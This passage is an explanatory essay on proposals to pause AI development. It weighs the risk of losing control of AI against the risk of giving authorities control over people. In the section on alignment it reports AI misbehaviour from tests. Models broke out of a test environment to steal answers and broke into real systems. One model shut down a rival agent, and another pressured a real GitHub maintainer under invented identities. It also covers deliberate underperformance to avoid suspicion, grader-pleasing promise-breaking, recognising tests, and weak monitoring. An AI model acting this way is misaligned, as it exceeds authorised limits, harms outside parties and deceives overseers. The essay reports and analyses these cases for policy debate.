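# Pausing AI: Protection Against Loss of Control or Control Over People?

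## What an AI pause is and why it divides people

An AI pause is any measure that deliberately halts, slows or conditionally bans work on more capable artificial intelligence. Proposals since 2023 have included a six-month halt to large training runs, a ban on one kind of system, prison for anyone who builds it, and a mandatory wait between successive models. Supporters mainly want to prevent a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that shape their future. Many opponents worry about control over people, meaning the power of a state, company or international body to restrict what people may do, build, publish or know.

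### Frontier models, compute and superintelligence

The dispute is over training frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random. During training, the network predicts the next word in a passage of text, and software measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the network predicts well enough to write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Engineers never program in the rules by which the finished model behaves, so when it misbehaves there is no faulty line of code to find. This is a large part of why alignment, making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity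 intend, is hard.

All this arithmetic takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, most of which comes from specialised chips. More compute has generally meant more capable models. It is also easier to monitor than ideas because inspectors can count chips, which makes it a practical target for a pause. Some proposals therefore rest on a FLOP threshold, a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. But training methods and chips improve every year, and a threshold that stops the strongest models today will let through equally strong ones later unless regulators keep lowering it.

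Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human intellectual abilities. The US government has recently made the term less clear. Business Standard, in *US AI accord* (2026), reported that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Despite its name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed, is a voluntary set of safety checks for ordinary advanced models and is unrelated to prohibiting superintelligence.

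Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors, made the question urgent in 2026. Researchers already have models write code and analyse experiments. A better model does this work faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. Gains can therefore compound once models do the research, whereas research done by humans continues at roughly the same speed when a model improves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that by June Anthropic's Claude models were writing the large majority of the code that went into the company's codebase. How much acceleration follows is uncertain, because experiments still need chips and time however quickly a model can design them.

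### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The modern debate began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Companies were to pause voluntarily and in a "public and verifiable" way, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write common safety protocols, while work on existing models and AI development in general continued.

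A different design ties the halt to evidence. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop when a test finds them. The principle already had some support. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 per cent thought AGI laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such a scheme doesn't require anyone to set a date in advance, but it depends entirely on the quality of the tests.

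On 22 October 2025 the same institute released a much shorter text. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition has no end date and, as worded, covers everyone. The Statement does not specify who would certify the consensus, how to measure public buy-in or who would enforce the prohibition. Its preamble describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), sets a slightly lower threshold of "most". In the press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, insisted that the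 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounted to requiring adequate safety measures.

The range of signatories drew as much attention as the demand. More than 700 people signed initially, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the current approach to AI. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the Vatican's AI expert Paolo Benanti. The institute has since listed 134,015 signatures.

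Others have tried to turn the idea into law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects disaster if companies build superintelligence with present methods, has drafted a treaty under which states would halt the work leading to it, with no fixed end. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also make companies suspend advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established its rules. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and firms a "corporate death penalty". The bill defines superintelligence far more broadly than the Statement does, including systems that match human performance across a broad range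 of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a strict reading, this might cover models already on sale. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

People inside the companies favour the word "pacing". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the incident forced the company to pause its own model training. On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that competition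 keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

Under this proposal, no one has to stop anything yet. Some coverage missed this. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described the signatories as urging the government to slow development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Prominent signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, but a tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026),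 using LinkedIn headcounts, put the share who had signed at only 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff.

Firmer calls followed in the autumn. On 4 September, state lawmakers called on the companies to pace development together without waiting for new law, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei then asked for slower progress under outside inspection, but said that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

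### Two fears about control

Supporters of the precautionary case argue that the risk of losing control of AI justifies a pause even before anyone has proved the danger. Companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than any person, they say, and no one knows how to guarantee that such a system will do what humans intend. Societies usually learn to govern a technology from its accidents, but they might not get that chance with a system that can outplan its overseers and keep them from switching it off. Because no firm will stop by itself while its rivals carry on, supporters want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe, and to leave the rest of AI alone. They accept the delay because humanity can make up for a few lost years of progress but might never recover from a loss of control.

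People who make the liberty objection argue that a pause is, or would lead to, unjustified control over people. To enforce it, an authority would have to find out who owns powerful chips and what they run on them. It would also need the power to search and punish for as long as the pause lasts. As chips and methods improve, these controls would extend to smaller computers and perhaps to published ideas. The objectors point out that experts disagree about the catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent, while governments are known to have abused emergency powers. A pause could also leave the strongest AI in the hands of governments and a few approved firms. They argue that in a free society the state must justify restrictions, and researchers need not first prove their work harmless.

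The two sides use "control" in different senses. One side fears that humans will lose control of AI, and the other fears that some people will gain control over others. A rule that every developer must be able to shut down its own models increases human control of AI and restricts almost no one except developers. A licence for owning chips restricts people directly, and it lowers the risk from AI only if it stops a dangerous training run. Preventing one danger would not necessarily prevent the other. A government with total power over its citizens could still lose control of its AI, and an AI that perfectly obeyed its owner could be used to control everyone else.

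### The 2023 debate among people who feared AI

Even people who fear AI disagree about whether to pause it, as a 2023 debate organised by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism showed. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that everyone taking part thought AI dangerous, possibly dangerous enough to destroy the world. They still could not agree on what a pause was, whether it could work or whether it would help.

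The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause proposed in the open letter, though many participants had signed the letter. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run even without a pause. Participants also described a "compute overhang", in which hardware would keep improving during the pause and developers would restart with a sudden leap instead of the gradual steps that let researchers find faults in weaker systems. The most safety-minded firms were also the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to everyone else.

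Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, in which leading developers would wait to stop until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. David Manheim wanted a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and a pause until it was ready. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause. She expected one to lead to secret laboratories, drive the least careful researchers to countries outside the agreement, and tempt governments to go to war with those countries. Alexander reports her view that a treaty strong enough to succeed would involve some degree of global tyranny. Manheim answered that treaties often do some good without succeeding completely, and that none so far had produced a tyranny.

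Two other critics also worried about people gaining too much power. Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could become indefinite and require increasingly draconian pressure to maintain, though he was willing to consider licensing. Quintin Pope thought the biggest threat from AI was that power would be centralised in the hands of dictators or corporations, and he opposed rules that would favour a few supposedly safer companies. Alexander himself put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but he thought a century without AI would more likely than not end in catastrophe or social collapse. He favoured, at most, short and carefully designed pauses.

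Manheim came to believe that the participants disagreed mostly about predictions, not values. Those who thought alignment was going well opposed a pause, and he thought most of the pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe. He may well be right about this group, which came largely from one community with a shared concern for the long-term future. But predictions less obviously explain the views of someone who would reject compulsory limits on research even if the limits worked as intended.

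Some people who welcomed *Pacing the Frontier* also fear state power. In one of the responses Mowshowitz collected, Daniel Faggella described the statement as a path between "international tyranny and lock-in" and the release of uncontrollable AI. Lock-in means a political order so entrenched that nobody can change it. An OpenAI employee who signed the statement also promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". Micah Carroll, another OpenAI employee who signed, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

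## The case for a pause: preventing loss of control

Set out as an argument, the precautionary case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers may be able to build superintelligence with current methods.
2. Nobody can yet reliably align or control it.
3. If humans lost control of it, they could not win control back.
4. Extra time would lower the risk.
5. So development should wait.

The four premises alone don't establish that AI development should be paused. Someone could accept all of them and still oppose a pause, because they think waiting would do more harm than good or that a state needs firmer grounds before it forbids research. Supporters respond by putting the burden of proof on developers. The case for a pause relies more heavily on this step if the premises are poorly supported.

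### Premise 1: superintelligence may be reachable with current methods

The premise requires only a realistic chance, and the best evidence for one is the speed of AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, spent several months in 2026 studying how much Anthropic's models accelerate the company's own work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing the research. METR's team had not expected a large speed-up. They saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

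If AI progress stayed twice as fast, developers would cover ten years of progress in five. Runaway progress would require the speedup itself to keep growing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

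None of this shows that current methods will lead to superintelligence. But a precaution doesn't require proof that they will, and in late 2026 it is hard to call the possibility remote.

### Premise 2: nobody can yet reliably align or control it

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to judge the risk of losing control of it from today's models. Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misalignment in its own models will lead to catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models deployed by summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026), the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, partly because of how its newest model, Mythos 5, behaved in tests. In one controlled experiment, several Claude agents competed in a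 shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its "low" risk rating on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its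 monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief, and its three contributors worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. The reviewers' reasoning matters more to the precautionary case than the rating does, because if limited ability keeps the models safe, that reassurance will not last as their ability grows.

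#### Models that learn to please the grader

It is hard to be confident that a model has learned to do what its developers want. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that has learned to do what its developers want behaves identically to one that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards.

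*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task that pushed it to break the promise.

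The late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points late. A second test, which pressed the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed the results comparatively little.

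These models had no safety training, so they were not the ones the public used. The evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. On 4 December 2026, the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and finding no such effect. Olmo 3 may lack the effect, but the result may also be uninformative, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results and warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

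*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, describes a more reassuring finding from Anthropic. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible, so that cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat readily. But on requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Researchers could get it to do these things, however, by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. The result is reassuring because the cheating did not spread to unrelated requests, but worrying because presenting a harmful request as a test could override the model's ethics.

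#### Models that recognise tests

If models can recognise tests, good test results prove less. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 faced a stated conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences, treated it as a test, and wrote what the user wanted. Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about it. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic lists as one limit of its risk assessment that test awareness may be more common than it thinks.

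A model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones, which is just as worrying. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 failed to get protected information out of a simulated network and turned to a real software project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model often reasoned that its real targets were simulated, despite repeated information that they were real people. When Anthropic replayed the session from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The attack failed, and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Still, the model's belief that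 it was in a test offers little reassurance if it can't reliably tell when it is in one.

#### Improvement, or better test-taking?

The companies do sometimes pause development or shelve a release. On 7 August OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that it crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

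A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored far better. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company, that measures how often models cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any model, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Several other developers' models cheated at least 10 per cent of the time. Gray Swan warns that even small rates add up, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. Over 100 independent opportunities, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once, and one with a rate of 4.1 per cent would be almost certain to.

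A lower score could mean that OpenAI fixed the problem in a few weeks or that it produced a model better at passing such tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's advice that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Even real improvement may not lower the total risk, because people give better models more responsibility and watch them less. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* reports Anthropic's observation that a model can be the company's best aligned so far and also the one whose failures are most dangerous.

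#### Belrose's optimism about alignment

Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, expected alignment to go well because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network. Parents have no such access to a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. She argued that the training algorithm is almost impossible to trick because it adjusts the whole network towards better answers. A secret plan to kill people would not improve the answers, so training would tend to remove it. She also thought critics confused alignment with robustness, since a model that a clever user can talk into saying something harmful may still be trying to do what people want, as a gullible but loyal assistant would.

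The o3 results expose a gap in the first argument. Training removes behavior that lowers the score, but a habit of pleasing the grader raises it. Belrose may still be right about murder plots, but her argument is less reassuring about a system that does what it expects someone to reward, once that system is too capable for anyone to grade.

### Premise 3: humans could not reverse a failure

The argument for this premise is that an AI system will usually do better at its goal, whatever that is, with more resources and without interference. A capable system with the wrong goal therefore has reason to copy itself elsewhere and prevent its own shutdown, even if it doesn't hate anyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the problem to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch.

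So far humans have been able to contain the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after a testing partner mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The company notified everyone affected. It found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Less encouragingly, Anthropic did not discover one of the break-ins, which happened in January 2026, until August.

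Belrose accepts that there might be only one chance to align AI if it improves in a sudden jump, and thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps. She expects gradual progress by default, with each system only modestly stronger than the last, so that researchers can use well-tested older models to help align the new one. METR's estimate of accelerating research makes gradual progress a less safe assumption than it was in 2023. Her approach also depends on trustworthy AI overseers, but Anthropic has disclosed in a filing to US regulators that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved. Carrying out plans to hand more decisions to AI would make it even harder to correct problems late.

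The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity any time soon, because the usual story needs a long chain of unlikely events. One system would have to find a far better way to improve itself than its rivals had. It would have to keep improving across nearly every kind of task without its owners noticing or stopping it, and then develop goals so alien that it would kill everyone. Hanson expects AI to develop more as other technologies have, through gradual gains by many competing firms, and he worries more about regulators holding it back too much.

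The events in this chain are not independent, so together they are more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. For example, a system that improved itself to that degree would also be better at hiding what it was doing. The Hugging Face break-in, which surprised OpenAI, weakens the assumption that owners will notice in time. But it isn't evidence for the last event, a system acquiring alien goals, because the models involved were trying to get the answers to a test and showed no sign of such goals. People could also lose control without a single runaway system, by giving it up bit by bit to many systems.

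Hanson's second argument is about values. Even if AIs eventually replaced humans, he would regard them as our descendants, because we made them and our culture shaped them. Every generation hands the world to successors whose values would have shocked it, and he sees no good reason to treat AIs differently. On this view, a flourishing AI civilisation without humans could be a good future, perhaps better than a stagnant human one. People who accept this will be much less worried that a loss of control would be irreversible.

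One main reply is that we don't know whether AI systems would have any experiences, and most people would see little value in a civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. The other is that children don't usually kill their parents to succeed them. The precautionary case is partly about people alive now, who would lose their lives or their say in the future without having agreed to it. Someone who shares Hanson's hopes for AI successors could still want a pause long enough to find out what they would be like.

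### Premise 4: extra time would lower the risk

Belrose's strongest objections are to this premise. She argues that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so alignment researchers need to try ideas on capable models, see what goes wrong and adjust. A pause, in her view, would confine them to old models. As evidence, she cites the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. She thinks the theory they produced was mostly useless and sometimes misleading.

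The o3 experiment partly supports Belrose's objection. The problem was barely visible in the early snapshot but obvious in the late one, so researchers limited to the early snapshot might have missed it. But she was objecting in 2023 to a freeze at the level of GPT-4. A pause now would leave researchers with models that cheat, recognise tests and break into companies, which would give them plenty to study. Her objection would become stronger again if the pause lasted so long that studying these faults no longer helped researchers understand later systems.

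She predicted that secret laboratories in a paused country could rent hardware in another country over the internet, and that firms would design models that fell just outside the legal definition of a frontier model. She added that safety researchers, who would obey the rules, might need official permission for their own experiments. Nobody has tested these predictions, but anyone proposing a pause needs an answer to them.

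Her last worry was the compute overhang. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, which would make it 16 times higher after ten years. At that rate, it would rise by only about 7 per cent in 90 days and about 32 per cent in a year. The true figures would be larger because companies would also keep buying chips. Even so, the objection applies mainly to long pauses that end abruptly.

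Supporters reply that haste causes mistakes. In one small example, Anthropic wanted to disclose its break-ins quickly, so it used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for them and missed the January case. It later widened the search to about 481 million. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a more general danger in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Engineers in risky industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but deadlines now cut the time for scrutiny, and AI can draft a coherent document that nobody has really understood.

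People inside the companies have made similar complaints. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson's worries are mostly about ordinary harms, not extinction, so his account is useful evidence of haste but poor evidence of extinction risk. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reported. It is less certain that a compulsory pause would produce the same care, since firms might spend it preparing for the restart.

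### So should development wait?

Suppose building superintelligence within the next ten years carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which is half the figure Alexander gave for AI destroying the world. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the expected death toll would be 830 million, not counting anyone not yet born. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, each person would have about a 1 in 95 chance of dying this way each year.

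Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry may normally impose on members of the public. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, because they have chosen the job and are paid for it. A 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI over a decade, or about 1 per cent a year, would be about 100 times the public limit and ten times the workers' limit. Aviation rules are stricter still, requiring designers of large airliners to show that any single failure that could destroy the aircraft is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To meet the British public limit, the risk of extinction over the decade would have to be no more than 0.1 per cent. Even if the risk were 1 per cent rather than 10, it would be ten times too high.

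Sceptics object that engineers estimate the risks of airliners from tested parts and millions of flights, whereas 10 per cent is somebody's opinion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that critics should examine the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions that make such figures look precise. It predicts that most of the danger will come from people misusing powerful tools, for which remedies are more readily available. The criticism of the number is fair, but it may not help the case against a pause, because no regulator would certify an airliner on the grounds that nobody could work out how likely it was to crash.

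A better objection is that a pause deserves credit only for the part of the 10 per cent risk that it removes. If a pause cut the risk to 8 per cent, it would save 166 million lives in expectation. If secret laboratories and a rushed restart raised the risk to 11 per cent, the pause would lead to 83 million more deaths in expectation. So whether extra time would reduce the risk matters more to the decision than how large the risk is. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of AI, including lives saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled how much risk people might reasonably accept to have those benefits sooner.

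Because the evidence is so uncertain, the decision whether to pause depends a great deal on who has the burden of proof. Belrose argues that governments don't pause most new technologies, so advocates of a moratorium must show that its benefits would significantly outweigh its costs. Supporters of a pause put the burden on developers, as governments already do with aircraft and medicines. In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's current models was low, but they also thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. The review therefore supports continuing development if advocates must prove danger, and pausing if developers must prove safety.

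The case for putting the burden on developers gets stronger as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo. Barrett and colleagues note that showing a system is as reliable as aviation takes enormously more evidence than showing everyday reliability, and superintelligence belongs at the far end of that scale, if it belongs there at all. The same reasoning gives little support for stopping work on weaker systems whose failures people can repair. This burden also means little if companies judge their own compliance. The campaigner Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping from its safety policy a commitment to slow or stop on its own when it cannot provide enough assurance. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

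If developers must prove a system safe to a standard that no system could ever meet, the pause would never end. Supporters of a temporary pause would therefore have to specify beforehand what evidence would end it, and the 2025 Statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" doesn't do that. They would also need tests that a model can't pass merely by recognising that it is being tested, and no such tests currently exist.

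## What it means to say a pause controls people

If developers must prove a system safe before they build it, somebody has to judge the proof and stop those who fail. Critics who raise the liberty objection oppose giving anyone that power. They do so on three separate grounds, which they often fail to distinguish.

The charge that a pause controls people can be a claim about motive, effect or principle. The motive claim is that people who call for a pause want power or a commercial advantage and use safety as a pretext. The effect claim is that a pause needs such extensive powers to inspect and punish that officials will end up abusing them, whatever its supporters intended. The principle claim is that stopping people from building AI wrongs them even if honest officials enforce the pause well.

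Two commentators separated these claims after the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its Claude Fable model. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed the ban because it proved that a government can stop an AI company. He thought officials had acted from bad motives and "like a clown show", but that their motives hardly mattered. Prakash Narayanan, speaking on the same programme, agreed that technology firms had been deluded to think they were untouchable. But he called such selective, unstructured regulation "a small tyranny" and feared its effect would be to make people mistrust the government.

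### The motive claim

Peter Vessenes, an early Bitcoin entrepreneur, wrote in CoinDesk in 2023 that the open letter asking for a six-month halt, published a month earlier, was "a power grab in the guise of protecting us from AI dangers". He thought it would secure the lead of OpenAI and its allies. He asked readers to imagine that Microsoft and Dell had demanded a six-month halt to web browsers and new shopping sites in 1997, citing their own research on the dangers of the internet. He argued that people would now recognise such a demand as attempted regulatory capture, in which firms bend the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage.

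The comparison doesn't fit the letter well. A non-profit published the letter, and a halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor while giving rivals with weaker models six months to catch up. Vessenes also expected that nobody in the race would stop, in which case the letter could not have consolidated much.

Cruder versions of the argument persist, such as the claim in The Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* that the campaign for an AI moratorium is a Trojan horse for political censorship. Proving this would take, for example, private messages that contradict the public case or a draft law that exempts the people who wrote it. People who ask for rules that would stop their own work are less likely to be acting on a pretext. The Los Angeles Times reported that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the Sanders and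 Casar bill, which would suspend advanced development at their own companies. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the 2025 Statement, and it is hard to think of a scheme for power they would share. Even so, companies with other motives can benefit from a sincere campaign.

Proof that someone supports a pause for bad motives would reveal little about whether the pause is justified. A locksmith who campaigns for stronger locks may be greedy and still be right about the risk of burglary. Motives matter more when a law lets someone decide its details, because that person can write the exemptions.

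### The effect claim

Nora Belrose's warning about global tyranny concerns the effects of a pause, and she doesn't accuse anyone of wanting tyranny. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she also fears that a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause could concentrate immense power in one or a handful of AIs.

Many critics mix claims about a policy's effects with claims about its supporters' motives. From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* attacks a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI and accuses its writers of wanting regulatory capture. The essayist concedes that rules aimed at AI companies and chip makers at least leave ordinary users out, but he predicts that regulators would capture the companies and deputise them to censor or attack individuals, as he thinks happened with social media. This prediction is a much better argument than the title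 because someone could check its steps.

History gives the general worry some support. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could give full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator was not much more capable than his peers, who could punish him for staying on. During the twentieth century, by contrast, emergency powers often outlasted their emergencies. Rost cites the political theorists Ferejohn and Pasquino, who find that the mechanisms for ending such powers are weaker than those for granting them.

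The Fable ban is a small recent example. Anthropic had its models back within three weeks, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, even though the president's executive order disclaims one.

The effect claim would be weaker if a pause came with narrow powers, an expiry date and courts willing to enforce both, or if comparable regimes, such as those for nuclear material or new medicines, turned out to have stayed within their limits. Because the claim is about probability, the risk of tyranny under a pause has to be compared with the risk without one. A 5 per cent chance of entrenched tyranny would be a strong argument against a pause if the alternative carried no such risk, but a weak one if unrestricted AI development carried a 20 per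 cent chance of the same thing.

### The principle claim

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* devotes one sentence to the objection on principle, that companies and universities have a right to decide whether, and how fast, they will work on AI. It then turns to consequences, starting with the benefits that a moratorium would delay. Critics of a pause often assert this right in passing and argue mainly about the harms a pause would cause.

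The claim that a pause controls people doesn't depend on anyone misbehaving, so even a perfect record of well-behaved inspectors couldn't refute it. Refuting it requires showing that nobody has a right to do what the pause forbids. Almost everyone accepts that nobody has a right to build a nuclear weapon at home, even if they are careful and mean well. Evidence about loss of control matters here because it helps determine whether building superintelligence is more like that or more like writing a book, and so whether anyone has a right to do it.

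### Freedom from interference and freedom from domination

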